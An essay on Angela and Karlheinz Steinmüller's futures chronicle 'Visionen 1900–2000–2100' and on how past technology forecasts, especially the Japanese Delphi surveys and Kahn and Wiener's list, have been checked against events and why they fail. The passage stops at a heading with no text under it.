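# Karlheinz Steinmüller's Visionen 1900–2000–2100 and what past technology forecasts got wrong

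## The book and its authors

*Visionen 1900 – 2000 – 2100. Eine Chronik der Zukunft* (Visions: A Chronicle of the Future) is a 1999 German book by Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller, a married couple known as both science fiction authors and futures researchers. It has one short chapter for each year from 1900 to 2100, each about a future that people hoped for or feared. In 1997, Karlheinz Steinmüller had published a study of forecasting methods that dealt with what anyone could reasonably have expected and, among other things, compared technology forecasts with what later happened.

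Both works belong to futures studies (*Zukunftsforschung*), the systematic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. Steinmüller holds that the future is open and that futures researchers therefore have no single coming world to describe. This makes it important to distinguish visions from forecasts. A vision is a picture of a hoped-for or feared future, and it need not claim to be a prediction. A forecast is a reasoned statement that something will happen, usually by a stated time. For example, a painting of a city full of moving pavements is a vision, while an engineer's written claim that a third of Berlin's commuters will ride them by 1960 is a forecast, which anyone can check once that year has passed.

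### From solid-state physics to futures studies

Karlheinz Steinmüller came to the field indirectly, according to his career summary, *Biographische Daten und Publikationen*. Born in 1950 in Klingenthal, in southern East Germany, he studied physics in Chemnitz and Berlin and took a diploma in theoretical solid-state physics. He then switched to philosophy at Berlin's Humboldt University. His 1977 doctoral thesis was on the machine theory of life, the doctrine that organisms are essentially mechanisms and can be explained like machines.

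From 1977 to 1982 he worked at the Central Institute for Cybernetics and Information Processes, part of East Germany's Academy of Sciences. He built mathematical models and computer simulations of systems that combine ecology and economics, especially farmland, and worked on the theory of population dynamics. In this kind of work, the modeller describes mathematically how quantities such as a crop, a pest and a supply of nutrients affect one another, chooses starting values, and has the computer calculate how they change over time. Because the results depend on the assumed starting values and rates, they are much more like a scenario than a prophecy. A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, usually presented alongside alternatives.

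In 1982 he left the institute to write full time with Angela Steinmüller, and they worked as freelance authors until 1991. Together they have written four science fiction novels, many volumes of stories, essays, radio plays and a biography of Charles Darwin. They came first in a 1989 poll of the most popular science fiction authors in East Germany.

Writing about the future in East Germany was unusual work because the state already had an official version of it. The Steinmüllers later studied the country's science fiction, the genre they had worked in, in *Vorgriff auf das Lichte Morgen* (Anticipating the Bright Tomorrow), first published in 1995. Its chapter on how the genre portrayed technology is titled "Communism = Soviet power + atomic power", a play on Lenin's slogan about electrification. A companion volume from 2025 has a chapter on censorship titled "The future by command". When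 the couple compiled *Visionen*, they had already seen the future their government had planned disappear within about a year.

Karlheinz Steinmüller began working professionally in futures studies in 1991, when he joined the Secretariat for Futures Studies in Gelsenkirchen as a researcher and project leader. In 1997 he was a founding partner of Z_punkt, a foresight consultancy for companies and public bodies. He became its scientific director in 2001, and he has taught on the futures studies master's course at the Free University of Berlin since 2010. The projects he lists include scenarios for the European Environment Agency and a 2019 project for the German armed forces on wild cards, which are events judged unlikely that would have very large effects and overturn existing forecasts. As a critic of forecasting, he knows from practice how the studies are made and what clients want from them,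 but he also sells foresight and so has a professional interest in concluding that it can be done well.

### A chapter for every year

The chronicle runs to 598 pages, just under three per year covered. Klaus Burmeister edited it for the publisher; he and Karlheinz Steinmüller had published a collection on futures studies and science fiction in 1992. *Visionen 1900 – 2000 – 2100* (Steinmüller and Steinmüller, 1999) draws on science, technology, the arts, architecture, politics, ecology and literature. The Steinmüllers describe it as, in a way, a cultural history of thinking about the future.

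The year at the head of a chapter means different things in the two halves of the book. In the 101 chapters from 1900 to 2000, it is the year in which a vision arose, or a year close to it, so a picture of the year 2000 drawn in 1920 would belong under 1920. The other 100 chapters cover 2001 to 2100. The Steinmüllers, writing in 1999, could not know which visions would arise in those years, so they spread the visionary thinking of their own day across the coming century.

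The fullest contemporary account of the book's contents is Stephan Bröchler's review (2000), *Vergangene Zukünfte – Zukunftspfade aus der Gegenwart* (Past Futures, Future Paths from the Present). Bröchler, of the distance-learning university in Hagen, wrote it for a newsletter on technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society. He compares the book to a train that starts in 1900 and stops once a year, with a small story of the future at every station. Some of the visions of the twentieth century came true, some changed along the way, and people abandoned others.

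For the twenty-first century, Bröchler explains, the authors first worked out a set of themes and then developed individual visions from them. He gives an example of each:

| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Internet | Shopping from home by mouse click |
| Nanorobots | Miniature combat "synsects" |
| Space travel | Hotels in Earth orbit |
| Biotechnology | Children made to order |
| Energy, environment and transport | Solar power stations |
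| Lifestyles | Tailor-made dreams |
| A divided humanity | Climate catastrophe |

The authors scattered wild cards between these, including a worldwide epidemic and an ecological disaster. Quite a few of the twentieth century's most consequential visions had little to do with machines, and the chronicle also includes visions of world peace, democracy and equal rights, as well as visions of racial ideology and world domination.

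Bröchler found the book's futures scientifically sound and well told, which he credited to the authors' double profession. He thought the year-by-year order kept the collection from being a mere *Kessel Buntes*, a "colourful cauldron" (also the name of East German television's Saturday variety show). He praised the authors for setting seemingly technical visions, such as wireless telegraphy or the development of computing, in their social, political and ecological context. He also liked that the tone showed neither euphoria about technology nor naive faith that society can shape the future at will. He worried that the title might lead people to expect something esoteric, but he judged that the authors had avoided being mistaken for fortune-tellers. He recommended the book to researchers and the general public.

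The German edition of *Vogue* called the book reading "still for the day after tomorrow" and free of millennium fads. The Steinmüllers chose that quote to advertise the book on their own page, so it is weak evidence of how the book was received. Bröchler's review is stronger evidence, but he too judged the book as a survey of ideas. Neither he nor *Vogue* could know in 1999 or 2000 how accurate the second half would prove.

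### Visions, designs and forecasts

In his 1997 study, Steinmüller sorted older ideas about future technology into technological visions, technical designs and actual forecasts. His examples were Jules Verne, Leonardo da Vinci and H. G. Wells. The distinction matters because each kind can go wrong in a different way.

In Verne's novel *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), the travellers leave Florida in a shell fired from a giant cannon. Verne was telling a story, so it makes little sense to count the cannon as a failed forecast or the Florida launch site as a successful one. Leonardo's drawings of flying machines are designs, and the fair test of a design is whether it would work if someone built it. That test has no deadline, since a sound design can go unbuilt for centuries for lack of a suitable engine.

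Wells is the one whose forecasts can be checked, because he said what he expected and, for the aeroplane, by when. In *Anticipations* (1901), his attempt to reason his way through the coming century, he thought a successful aeroplane would fly and come home safely long before 2000, and very probably before 1950. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, so he was right about the event but far too cautious about the date. He also could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking, but by 1915 German submarines were destroying merchant shipping on a large scale.

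A chronicle of visions is much harder to check against what happened. The years in its first half record when each vision originated, so they set no deadline for it to come true. The Steinmüllers also chose one vision per year to make a cultural history, and a vision can be memorable because it was strange, influential or frightening, whether or not it came true. A hit rate for the 101 chapters would therefore reflect the Steinmüllers' taste at least as much as the foresight of the twentieth century. A fair hit rate needs a complete set of forecasts from a known source, such as all the statements in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey of experts in several rounds.

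Forecasts are also hard to judge because communicating them changes the future, as Elke Seefried, a historian at the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich and Berlin, writes in her foreword to *2000 Revisited*, a German collection of essays on past visions of the year 2000. For example, someone predicts a disaster, and opponents mobilise and prevent it. The forecast then counts as wrong, although the warning may have done exactly what its author wanted. Visions are at least as exposed to this problem, since people often spread them to bring about a future or prevent it.

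Old visions are a good record of the time they came from. *2000 Revisited* gives a nice example, *Richtung 2000* (Heading for 2000), a film by Arno Schmuckler and Peter Kerstan that the West German broadcaster ZDF showed in February 1972. At the end of a fifteen-minute journey, its hero, a Mr B., rents an electric city car and drives to work at a data bank, which sells scientific findings to universities, hospitals and politicians. That sounds rather good for 1972, but he pays for the car by putting a coin in a slot, and punched cards rattle behind him at the office. He also wonders what to do when he retires at fifty.

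Mr B.'s morning is almost impossible to score. Short-term electric car hire exists, and so do companies that sell access to research, but the coin and the cards are wrong, and it is unclear whether that makes one hit, two half-hits or a miss. The retirement age is more interesting, because the film describes Mr B. as the product of an epoch that took work for the meaning of life, as though that epoch were nearly over. Germany has since been raising its standard retirement age towards 67. The filmmakers predicted devices fairly well but were badly wrong about how society would use the wealth those devices produced, and a simple count of hits would hide that difference.

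### The new century's visions in 2026

The chapters on the years after 2000 are more tempting to check than the earlier ones, because readers can now compare a quarter of them with what happened. But they describe possible futures, and a vision that has not come true by 2026 still could before the chronicle ends in 2100.

Shopping by mouse click is ordinary now, and it was barely a vision even in 1999. The prediction deserves less credit as foresight than its accuracy suggests, because Amazon had opened its German shop in October 1998, a year before the book came out. Anyone writing about online shopping by then was extending something that already worked, and the open question was how far it would spread.

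Hotels in orbit have fared worse. Paying guests arrived almost at once, starting with the American businessman Dennis Tito in 2001, but they still sleep in a research station, the International Space Station, at prices that only the very rich or their sponsors can afford. The idea of an orbital hotel was technically sound in 1999 and still is, but there has been no way to take ordinary customers into orbit at a price they would pay.

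The worldwide epidemic is the book's most striking match with later events, and the easiest to overrate. Covid-19 spread around the world in 2020, and Steinmüller worked on a project called "Gamechanger Corona" that year. But the book included the epidemic as a wild card to widen the range of futures a reader would consider, not as a forecast. It is also not very surprising that such an event would happen at some point in the chronicle's hundred years. If a severe pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent over the first twenty years and about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over the century.

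## How old forecasts are checked against events

Delphi studies provide the complete lists of forecasts needed to calculate a fair hit rate. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method in the 1950s. Japan's government has used it since 1971 to survey future technology about every five years, looking roughly thirty years ahead. Much of the evidence on how Delphi forecasts turn out comes from Japan because no other country has such a long unbroken series.

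### How a Delphi study works

Panels of specialists first write the statements, which the Japanese organisers call topics. Each topic names a technology and a stage it will reach: scientific explanation, development, practical use or widespread use. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), summarises the fifth survey, which had 1,149 topics in 16 fields. In July 1991 NISTEP sent the questionnaire to 3,334 people, mostly from companies and universities, and 2,781 answered. They rated each topic's importance, said when they expected it to happen and named the obstacles.

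The organisers then put the dates for each topic in order and mark the middle one, the median, along with the points a quarter and three quarters of the way through. If five experts answer 1995, 1998, 2002, 2010 and 2030, the median is 2002. In the second round the same people see these results and can change their answers. Nobody sees who gave which answer, so a famous professor cannot sway the others by reputation. NISTEP held that round in December 1991, and 2,385 people replied. The median of the last round becomes the forecast.

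A median hides the views of the few people who know better. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, gives cloning as an example. Experts in the sixth survey expected someone to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. In February 1997, just after they had filled in the questionnaire, Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. The experts surveyed in 1971 were more accurate. They expected a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000, and researchers reported cloned mice in 1998.

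### What counts as coming true

Assessors re-evaluate a study by choosing which statements to judge, deciding what would fulfil each one, comparing the predicted dates with the actual ones, and counting how many statements were fulfilled. Their choices at every step can change the result a lot.

One forecast in the fifth survey was that scientists would have the sequence of all the DNA bases in human chromosomes by 2010. It was seven years too cautious if judged by the Human Genome Project's announcement of a finished sequence in 2003. But about 8 per cent of the genome was still missing then, and researchers did not close the last gaps until 2022, or 2023 for the Y chromosome, so the forecast was more than a decade too optimistic if "all" is read literally. Forecasts of a "breakthrough" are even vaguer. Robert Ament found in 1970 that the word may mean the invention, the first pilot use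 or wide use, which can be decades apart. The Japanese practice of writing the stage into each topic removes some of this ambiguity, though assessors still have to decide how many users count as widespread use.

The Japanese assessors sort topics into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. A topic counts as partially realised if some of its contents have happened, or if it has happened from some points of view but not others. This definition can be very generous. One topic in the fifth survey was that humanity would help bring the earth's heat budget into balance by 2016, by using natural energy sources and producing less waste heat. At the end of 2009, more than five years early, the assessors marked it as partially realised, although the planet was warming then and still is.

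The assessors also did not compare expected and actual years because, Yokoo explains, it is often hard to say in which year something happened. A "hit" in the Japanese figures therefore means that the forecast event had happened by the time of the check, even if it came ten years late.

### The Japanese survey of 1971

The first survey had 644 statements. In his 1997 study, Steinmüller reports that about 530 of them could be judged some twenty years later, and that 28 per cent of these had come true fully and 40 per cent partly. That makes about 148 full hits, 212 partial hits and 170 misses. The hit rate depends on how much a partial hit is worth and on what one does with the other 114 statements:

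| Credit for a partial hit | Share of the 530 judged | Share of all 644 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 23% |
| Half | 48% | 39% |
| Full | 68% | 56% |

The right-hand column is too harsh because it counts every unjudged statement as a miss, including those not yet due. But even the record for the 530 can be summed up as either "more than two thirds came true" or "fewer than a third did".

NISTEP's official figure for full and partial hits together is 64 per cent, slightly lower than Steinmüller's. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) splits this into 28 per cent full and 36 per cent partial hits. The difference from Steinmüller's figure, about 21 statements, is entirely in the partial hits, which depend most on the assessors' judgement.

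The way the 530 topics were selected probably raised the success rate too. NISTEP's assessors took the topics that experts had expected to happen before 1991 and, apparently, added later-dated topics only if they had already happened. If so, the later-dated topics could only count as hits. If 30 topics got in this way, for example, removing them would lower the official rate from 64 to about 62 per cent. That is a small correction, but assessors could avoid the problem by settling the list before they look at the outcomes.

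In 1971 the experts made some impressive forecasts that Yokoo counts as realised. They expected a worldwide real-time network for booking transport and hotels by 1980, solar-cell materials with an efficiency above 20 per cent by 1984, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. The clearest miss was a traffic control system that would keep vehicles flowing smoothly through the largest cities by 1983. Later surveys moved the date to 1996, 1997, 1998 and then 2003, and Yokoo still lists it as unrealised.

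Steinmüller also points to the effect of the 1973 oil shock. Arab producers cut output that October, and the price of crude oil roughly quadrupled within months. Japan imported nearly all its oil, and its experts had filled in their questionnaires when energy was cheap, after a decade of very fast growth. Forecasts that depended on cheap energy suddenly became less likely to come true. In 1971 the organisers had put energy under a general heading for industry and resources, but in the second survey, in 1977, they listed "resources and energy" first.

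A shock like this affects many forecasts at once, which makes hit rates less precise than they look. If the 530 outcomes were independent, the standard error of a 68 per cent hit rate would be about two percentage points. The error is larger because many of the outcomes share a cause, such as the oil price, so a gap of a few points between two surveys is no evidence that one group of experts was better.

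### Later scorings in Japan and the United States

The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, compared the first five surveys about twenty years after each:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Full hits fell by almost two thirds, while the combined rate ended slightly higher than it began. The questions also got harder, so the fall in full hits does not necessarily mean that the experts got worse. About 24 per cent of the topics in the first survey had expected dates within ten years, compared with less than 2 per cent in the fifth. The institute also notes that later surveys had more topics about widespread use, which depends on society as well as engineering, and that assessors often marked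 these topics as partial.

*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), a newer scoring by the same institute, covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier assessors had marked as unrealised. The researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news articles, then sent the unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and finally had specialists review the verdicts. About 70 per cent of the topics had come true, again counting partial hits. A topic with an unclear definition could count as a partial hit if it had "more or less" happened.

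American forecasts from outside the Delphi tradition did worse. Wise (1976) compared American predictions with outcomes in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

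The best-known American list comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, named one hundred innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy (2017), an American grantmaker, calls this list perhaps the easiest part of the book to evaluate. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than 50 of the hundred forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80 per cent, 80 or more should have come true, so Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They did much better on computers and communication, where about 80 per cent of their forecasts were correct.

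The British economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics. This fits with Albright's result, because a forecaster can correctly list which innovations will exist and still underestimate how fast they will improve, an error that yes-or-no scoring misses.

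These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies counted successes differently. The Japanese assessors gave credit for partial and late hits, Albright's panel required timely ones, and Wise included predictions that were still coming true. Reviews that combine many studies, such as the 1994 review of 41 studies by Joseph Coates and colleagues, have to deal with similar differences.

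### Can anyone spot a good forecast in advance?

Steinmüller objected that these checks had produced no way to tell good forecasts from bad ones in advance. If so, a hit rate of 68 per cent is of little use to someone reading a new list of forecasts, because it does not show which ones are likely to fail.

This complaint was fair in 1997 but is less so now. Yokoo found that topics with early expected dates came true more often, and that topics the experts had rated as unimportant usually did worse. Forecasts about information technology were often fully realized, while those about transport and energy did badly. Albright's panel, working from an American list, also found that forecasts did best in computing. So a reader of a new survey has some reason to trust a near-term forecast about communications more than a distant one about energy.

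These rules are rough. In the fifth survey, experts dated 46 life-science topics later than 2010, and assessors found 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two late-dated topics had come true early. A late date was therefore a bad sign there, but in the life sciences it often meant the experts had been too cautious. Yokoo lists thirteen topics as more than five years early, including the one about the earth's heat budget, but all of them were only partly realised.

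Importance ratings are an even less reliable guide. The Institute for Future Engineering found that many of the topics rated important in the first survey had failed, whereas those that came true in the fifth had been rated highly. The ratings also change with recent events. The Japanese science journalist Koiwai (2026) reports that the importance score of a lightweight sensor for detecting infections rose from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44 in a 2021 follow-up, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the twelfth survey, whose general report NISTEP published in March 2026, the top five topics were about battery recycling, floods, river defences, cybersecurity and weather forecasting. Only the cybersecurity topic had been in the top ten in 2021. Experts may have good reasons to change their priorities after a disaster, but scores that change this much in five years are unlikely to be much use for forecasting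 the next thirty.

Choosing better experts would probably not help much, because Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. Harold Sackman, who himself worked at RAND, had criticised Delphi more broadly in 1974, arguing that its users ignored the standards of survey research, chose their experts carelessly and mistook pressure to conform for real agreement. Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review of the research found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and it also attributed the consensus mainly to group pressure.

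Later Japanese work is consistent with part of this criticism. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of the tenth survey and found that opinions converged in the second, especially on dates. For about a fifth of the topics, the expected date moved later by two or three years, a small shift next to the eighteen-year error on cloning. The convergence alone does not prove that anyone felt pressured, since people may also have learned from the group's answers, but it is poor evidence of accuracy.

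The most direct answer to Steinmüller's objection comes from forecasting tournaments. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran one in which thousands of people gave probabilities for political and economic events. The organisers used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty for an 80 per cent forecast is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so overconfidence greatly worsens a score. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning team, found that some people forecast better than others year after year, so a good record helped to identify good forecasters in advance. However, most of the questions closed within about a year, and someone who makes thirty-year forecasts has hardly any chance to build such a record.

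Researchers can also test forecasts of steady trends on past data. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* describes a decade of work on statistical models of performance curves, which track measures such as a technology's cost as it develops. With a long series, a researcher can forecast 2000 using only data up to 1990, compare the result with the known figure, and repeat this for many starting years and technologies. The typical error then gives a margin of error for the next forecast. This works for something like the price of solar panels, but not for an invention with no past data.

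### Accuracy or usefulness

Steinmüller also objected that accuracy is the wrong measure for a study meant to inform policy. The misses in the Japanese surveys give him some support. In the fifth survey, experts expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to reach almost every country by 2004. They also expected car navigation with fibre-optic gyroscopes to become common that year. Both count as misses because other technologies took over, but a ministry that had planned for worldwide data traffic and widespread car navigation would have prepared for the right things. According to Yokoo, the surveys sometimes included incompatible technologies as alternatives, so some of them were bound to fail. A perfect score would have required leaving out such alternatives, which would have made the surveys less useful.

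But a company that invested in ISDN exchanges or gyroscopes because of those forecasts would have lost money. How accurate a forecast must be depends on the decision it is used for. A forecast of the need may be enough to set a research budget, but someone buying equipment has to know which technology will succeed.

Steinmüller's test of a forecast is its usefulness, which has proved harder to measure than the number of correct predictions. For *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2010) interviewed and surveyed experts who had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007, asking how they saw the effect on policy. But participants have a reason to think their work mattered and may not see what happens inside a ministry. According to Cuhls (2016), who studies Japanese foresight, an evaluation of the programme found that policymakers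 did not know about the foresight work at all. A study unknown to policymakers fails Steinmüller's test even if its forecasts are good. Cuhls adds that the Delphi results had been better known earlier.

When policymakers read a forecast, they can change whether it comes true. Seefried points out that a warning may prevent the disaster it describes. A forecast can also help bring about what it promises. Mack, in *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, notes that forecasters often want to persuade people to act, for example to buy a product, and that convincing them can make the forecast come true. The Japanese surveys are especially open to this effect because the government began them to guide technology development. If officials fund the topics that experts rate as important, those topics will come true more often even if the experts had no special foresight. This may explain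 part of the link that Yokoo found between importance and success.

Cuhls's finding suggests that this effect was weak in recent years, since officials could hardly follow a survey they did not know about. It may have been stronger in the 1970s and 1980s, when the results were more popular, and companies and researchers may have read them even when ministers did not. To measure the effect, the organisers would have to keep a random half of the topics secret for twenty years and then compare the two halves. This would give a much better estimate of accuracy, but nobody could use the secret half of the survey.

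The Japanese archive is still growing. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in a conference paper on how the surveys have treated artificial intelligence, report that it held about 10,000 searchable topics after the twelfth survey. If assessors again wait twenty years, they will score the newest topics around 2045.

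## Why technology forecasts fail, and what Steinmüller does about it

A hit rate shows how often forecasts fail but not why. In his 1997 study, Steinmüller lists four sources of error: discoveries that nobody can foresee, new combinations of known technologies, the time horizon, and public funding that favours some lines of development over others. He adapted the list from Joseph Coates, the American futurist who reviewed 41 forecasting studies, and from Michael Saren and Douglas Brownlie, two British marketing scholars.

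### Discoveries and combinations

A discovery can suddenly make a trend irrelevant. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, are an example. The first, found in 1911, worked at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and by 1973 researchers had raised the record to about 23 degrees. At that rate, roughly 0.3 degrees a year, a superconductor that works in liquid nitrogen, at 77 degrees, would have arrived in about 2150. In 1986 two physicists at IBM's laboratory near Zurich found a new class of superconducting ceramics, and within a year other researchers had passed 90 degrees. More careful use of the old data would not have helped, because they were about different materials.

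Failing to foresee a combination of technologies is harder to excuse, since the parts already exist. The World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed in 1989, joined hypertext, an idea from the 1960s, to the existing internet. But the number of possible combinations makes the useful ones hard to find. The 1,149 topics in the fifth Japanese Delphi survey form about 660,000 pairs, most of them useless. Specialist panels also wrote the topics field by field, so no one was responsible for considering pairs that crossed fields.

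In *Die Zukunft der Technologien* (The Future of Technologies), Steinmüller and Steinmüller (2006) raise the possibility of a "grand convergence" of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. This idea may encourage readers to look for combinations across fields, but it is too general to help them choose among 660,000 pairs.

### Money that favours one path

Public funding can determine which of several workable technologies becomes standard. In the early 1950s engineers were considering many types of nuclear reactor. The American navy paid for the light-water type because it suited submarines, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used the same type. Light water later became the usual design in most of the world. A forecaster who had compared the reactors only on their merits as power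 stations could easily have picked another.

Forecasts can also fail because governments stop funding the technology. Popp (2022), in *Techno-Futurismus oder technologischer Humanismus?*, lists some failed forecasts from RAND's 1964 Delphi study. While Apollo's budget was rising steeply, the experts expected a temporary research base on the Moon by 1975 and industrial mining there by 1985. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4 per cent in 1966 and fell to about 1 per cent by 1975, and nobody has stood on the Moon since December 1972.

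Popp, an Austrian futures researcher, blames such errors on asking only technical experts, who judge what is feasible and overlook what people and institutions will accept. This fits the Moon base fairly well, since the main obstacle was political. It doesn't fit another forecast on the list, systematic control of the weather by 1980, because there the experts were wrong about the technology itself. Plenty of governments would have liked to control the weather, but nobody knew how, and nobody does now.

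### Near dates and far dates

According to a common rule of thumb, short-range forecasts are too optimistic and long-range forecasts too conservative. Steinmüller discusses an explanation that Coates and the American systems researcher Harold Linstone both give. When a technology is close, experts can already see the solution, but they underestimate the work of turning it into a reliable product. When it is far off, nobody has found a solution yet, so experts give a late date or none.

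Wells's caution about the aeroplane fits the rule. The RAND study fits it less well, because its experts also expected many motorways for self-driving cars by 2000. That date was 36 years away, which is surely long-range, and the forecast was still much too optimistic. Popp chose his examples because they failed, so they cannot show how common such errors were, but they do show that long-range forecasts can be too optimistic.

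Steinmüller argues that long-range forecasts suffer from too little imagination, not too little optimism, and his example is nuclear fusion. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Later experts kept giving dates a few decades away. ITER, the large experimental reactor under construction in southern France, was originally planned to start up in 2016. In 2024 its managers put the start of operation with the full fuel mix at 2039, and ITER is not designed to supply electricity.

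Steinmüller also points out that researchers promise early success because they need funding. Few ministries would pay for a result due in ninety years, but one due in twenty sounds worth paying for, and the minister who approves the money will probably have left office before anyone can check. The people who know a technology best are often the ones who need money for it, which might partly explain why Wise found that expertise in a subject did not make forecasts about it more accurate.

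An assessor re-evaluating a forecast can measure its optimism by subtracting the expected year from the actual one. This method can't measure a lack of imagination, because an invention that nobody thought of is not on the list of topics. A Delphi study could therefore be right about every topic it covered and still have missed the most important technology of its period.

Steinmüller rejects a more hopeful conclusion that Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew from the rule of thumb. Moravec reasoned that if near forecasts are too optimistic and far ones too conservative, the two errors should cancel somewhere in between, so forecasts about fifty years ahead are fairly accurate. This works only if optimism declines steadily as forecasts look further ahead and passes through the right level on the way. Fusion is evidence against that, since experts remained too optimistic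 about it at long range. And if long-range forecasts fail mainly from a lack of imagination, there is no opposite error to cancel the optimism.

Even if the average error of fifty-year forecasts were zero, individual forecasts could still be bad. If experts made ten such forecasts, and five of the technologies arrived 25 years early and five arrived 25 years late, the average error would be zero, but every date would be too far off to be useful.

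### Doubling every eighteen months

Trend extrapolation looks safer than expert opinion because it starts from measurements. The forecaster measures how fast something has been growing and assumes it will keep growing at the same rate. Steinmüller did this for computer performance from 1997 to 2015, assuming that it doubles every 18 months. Those 18 years contain twelve doublings, which multiply performance by 4,096. But he wrote that performance would grow a thousandfold, which takes only ten doublings, or fifteen years.

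Which figure came closer depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Growth, 1997 to 2015 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | about 4,100 times |
| Steinmüller's figure | 1,000 times |
| Fastest supercomputer | about 32,000 times |
| Transistors on a large Intel processor | about 750 times |
| Speed of a single processor core | about 100 times |

The supercomputer figure compares ASCI Red, the world's fastest machine in June 1997, with Tianhe-2, the fastest in 2015, on the same standard test. The transistor figure compares Intel's Pentium II with the company's largest server chip of 2014. The last row uses the annual growth rates in John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture. Steinmüller's figure of a thousand was quite close for transistors, closer than the correct calculation would have been. It was ten times too high for a single core and more than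 thirty times too low for supercomputers.

He also expected the growth to slow down, and it did. In Hennessy and Patterson's figures, the speed of a single core grew by about 52 per cent a year until 2003, 23 per cent until 2011 and 12 per cent until 2015. In the mid-2000s manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds much without overheating the chips, so they put several cores on each chip instead. Supercomputer builders took this much further. Tianhe-2 had about 430 times as many cores as ASCI Red had processors, but each core was only about 74 times as fast. Supercomputer growth slowed later, with the top machine's speed doubling about every 13 months from 1997 to 2013 and about every two years from then until 2024.

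The example shows how sensitive extrapolation is to the doubling time. Doubling every 24 months instead of every 18 gives a factor of 512 over 18 years instead of 4,096. Both rates were commonly used as versions of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. A forecaster in 1997 could have picked either rate and been wrong by a factor of eight, even with correct arithmetic.

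### The middle of a technology's life

Steinmüller holds that a technology becomes easier to predict as it moves from research to product development, and harder again as the product spreads. In research, nobody knows whether an idea will work. By the development stage, the principle is known to work, a company has set a budget and a date, and its engineers can estimate the remaining work. Once the product is on sale, its success depends on buyers, laws, competitors and prices.

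The American telephone company AT&T misjudged demand for its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera. The device worked, and commercial service began in Pittsburgh in 1970. Managers had talked of a million sets in use by 1980, but the service never had more than a few hundred customers. It was expensive, and so few people had a Picturephone that customers had hardly anyone to call.

Popp gives institutional and personal reasons why this last stage is so often slower than developers expect. Laws and norms change slowly, and so do buildings, transport systems and pension schemes designed to last for decades. People also hold on to habits and prejudices, and fear losing a familiar routine. His example is the paperless office, which forecasters announced in the late 1960s. The technology was fairly simple, yet Popp judged in 2022 that such offices were still very rare.

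These reasons explain delay better than sudden success. In the 1990s mobile phone companies treated text messaging as a minor extra, but within a few years customers were sending billions of messages. Habits can spread quickly when a product is cheap and friends already use it. So developers may misjudge the last stage in either direction. That is worse for a forecaster than a reliable delay, which could be added to the predicted date.

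Full hits fell as the Japanese surveys included more topics about widespread use, which agrees with Steinmüller's rule. But the price of a mass-produced technology often becomes easier to forecast as the technology spreads, because the data cover a longer period. The rule seems to hold for whether people will adopt a product, but less well for what it will cost.

### One timetable for the future

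Steinmüller's broadest criticism is that most forecasting studies assume a single path of development. This conflicts with the premise that the future is open. *Zukunftsforschung* (2022), an introduction from IZT, a Berlin institute for futures studies, also treats that premise as basic to the field.

A Delphi study can unintentionally present a single path into the future. The experts date each topic separately, and the organisers publish the median dates together. The result looks like a timetable, though nobody has checked whether all the events could happen in the same world. Even if they could, the whole timetable is much less likely to come true than any single entry. If ten forecasts are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

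Forecasts that depend on the same factor, such as the oil price, can also fail together, leaving a planner who prepared for only one future without an alternative.

### What Steinmüller recommends instead

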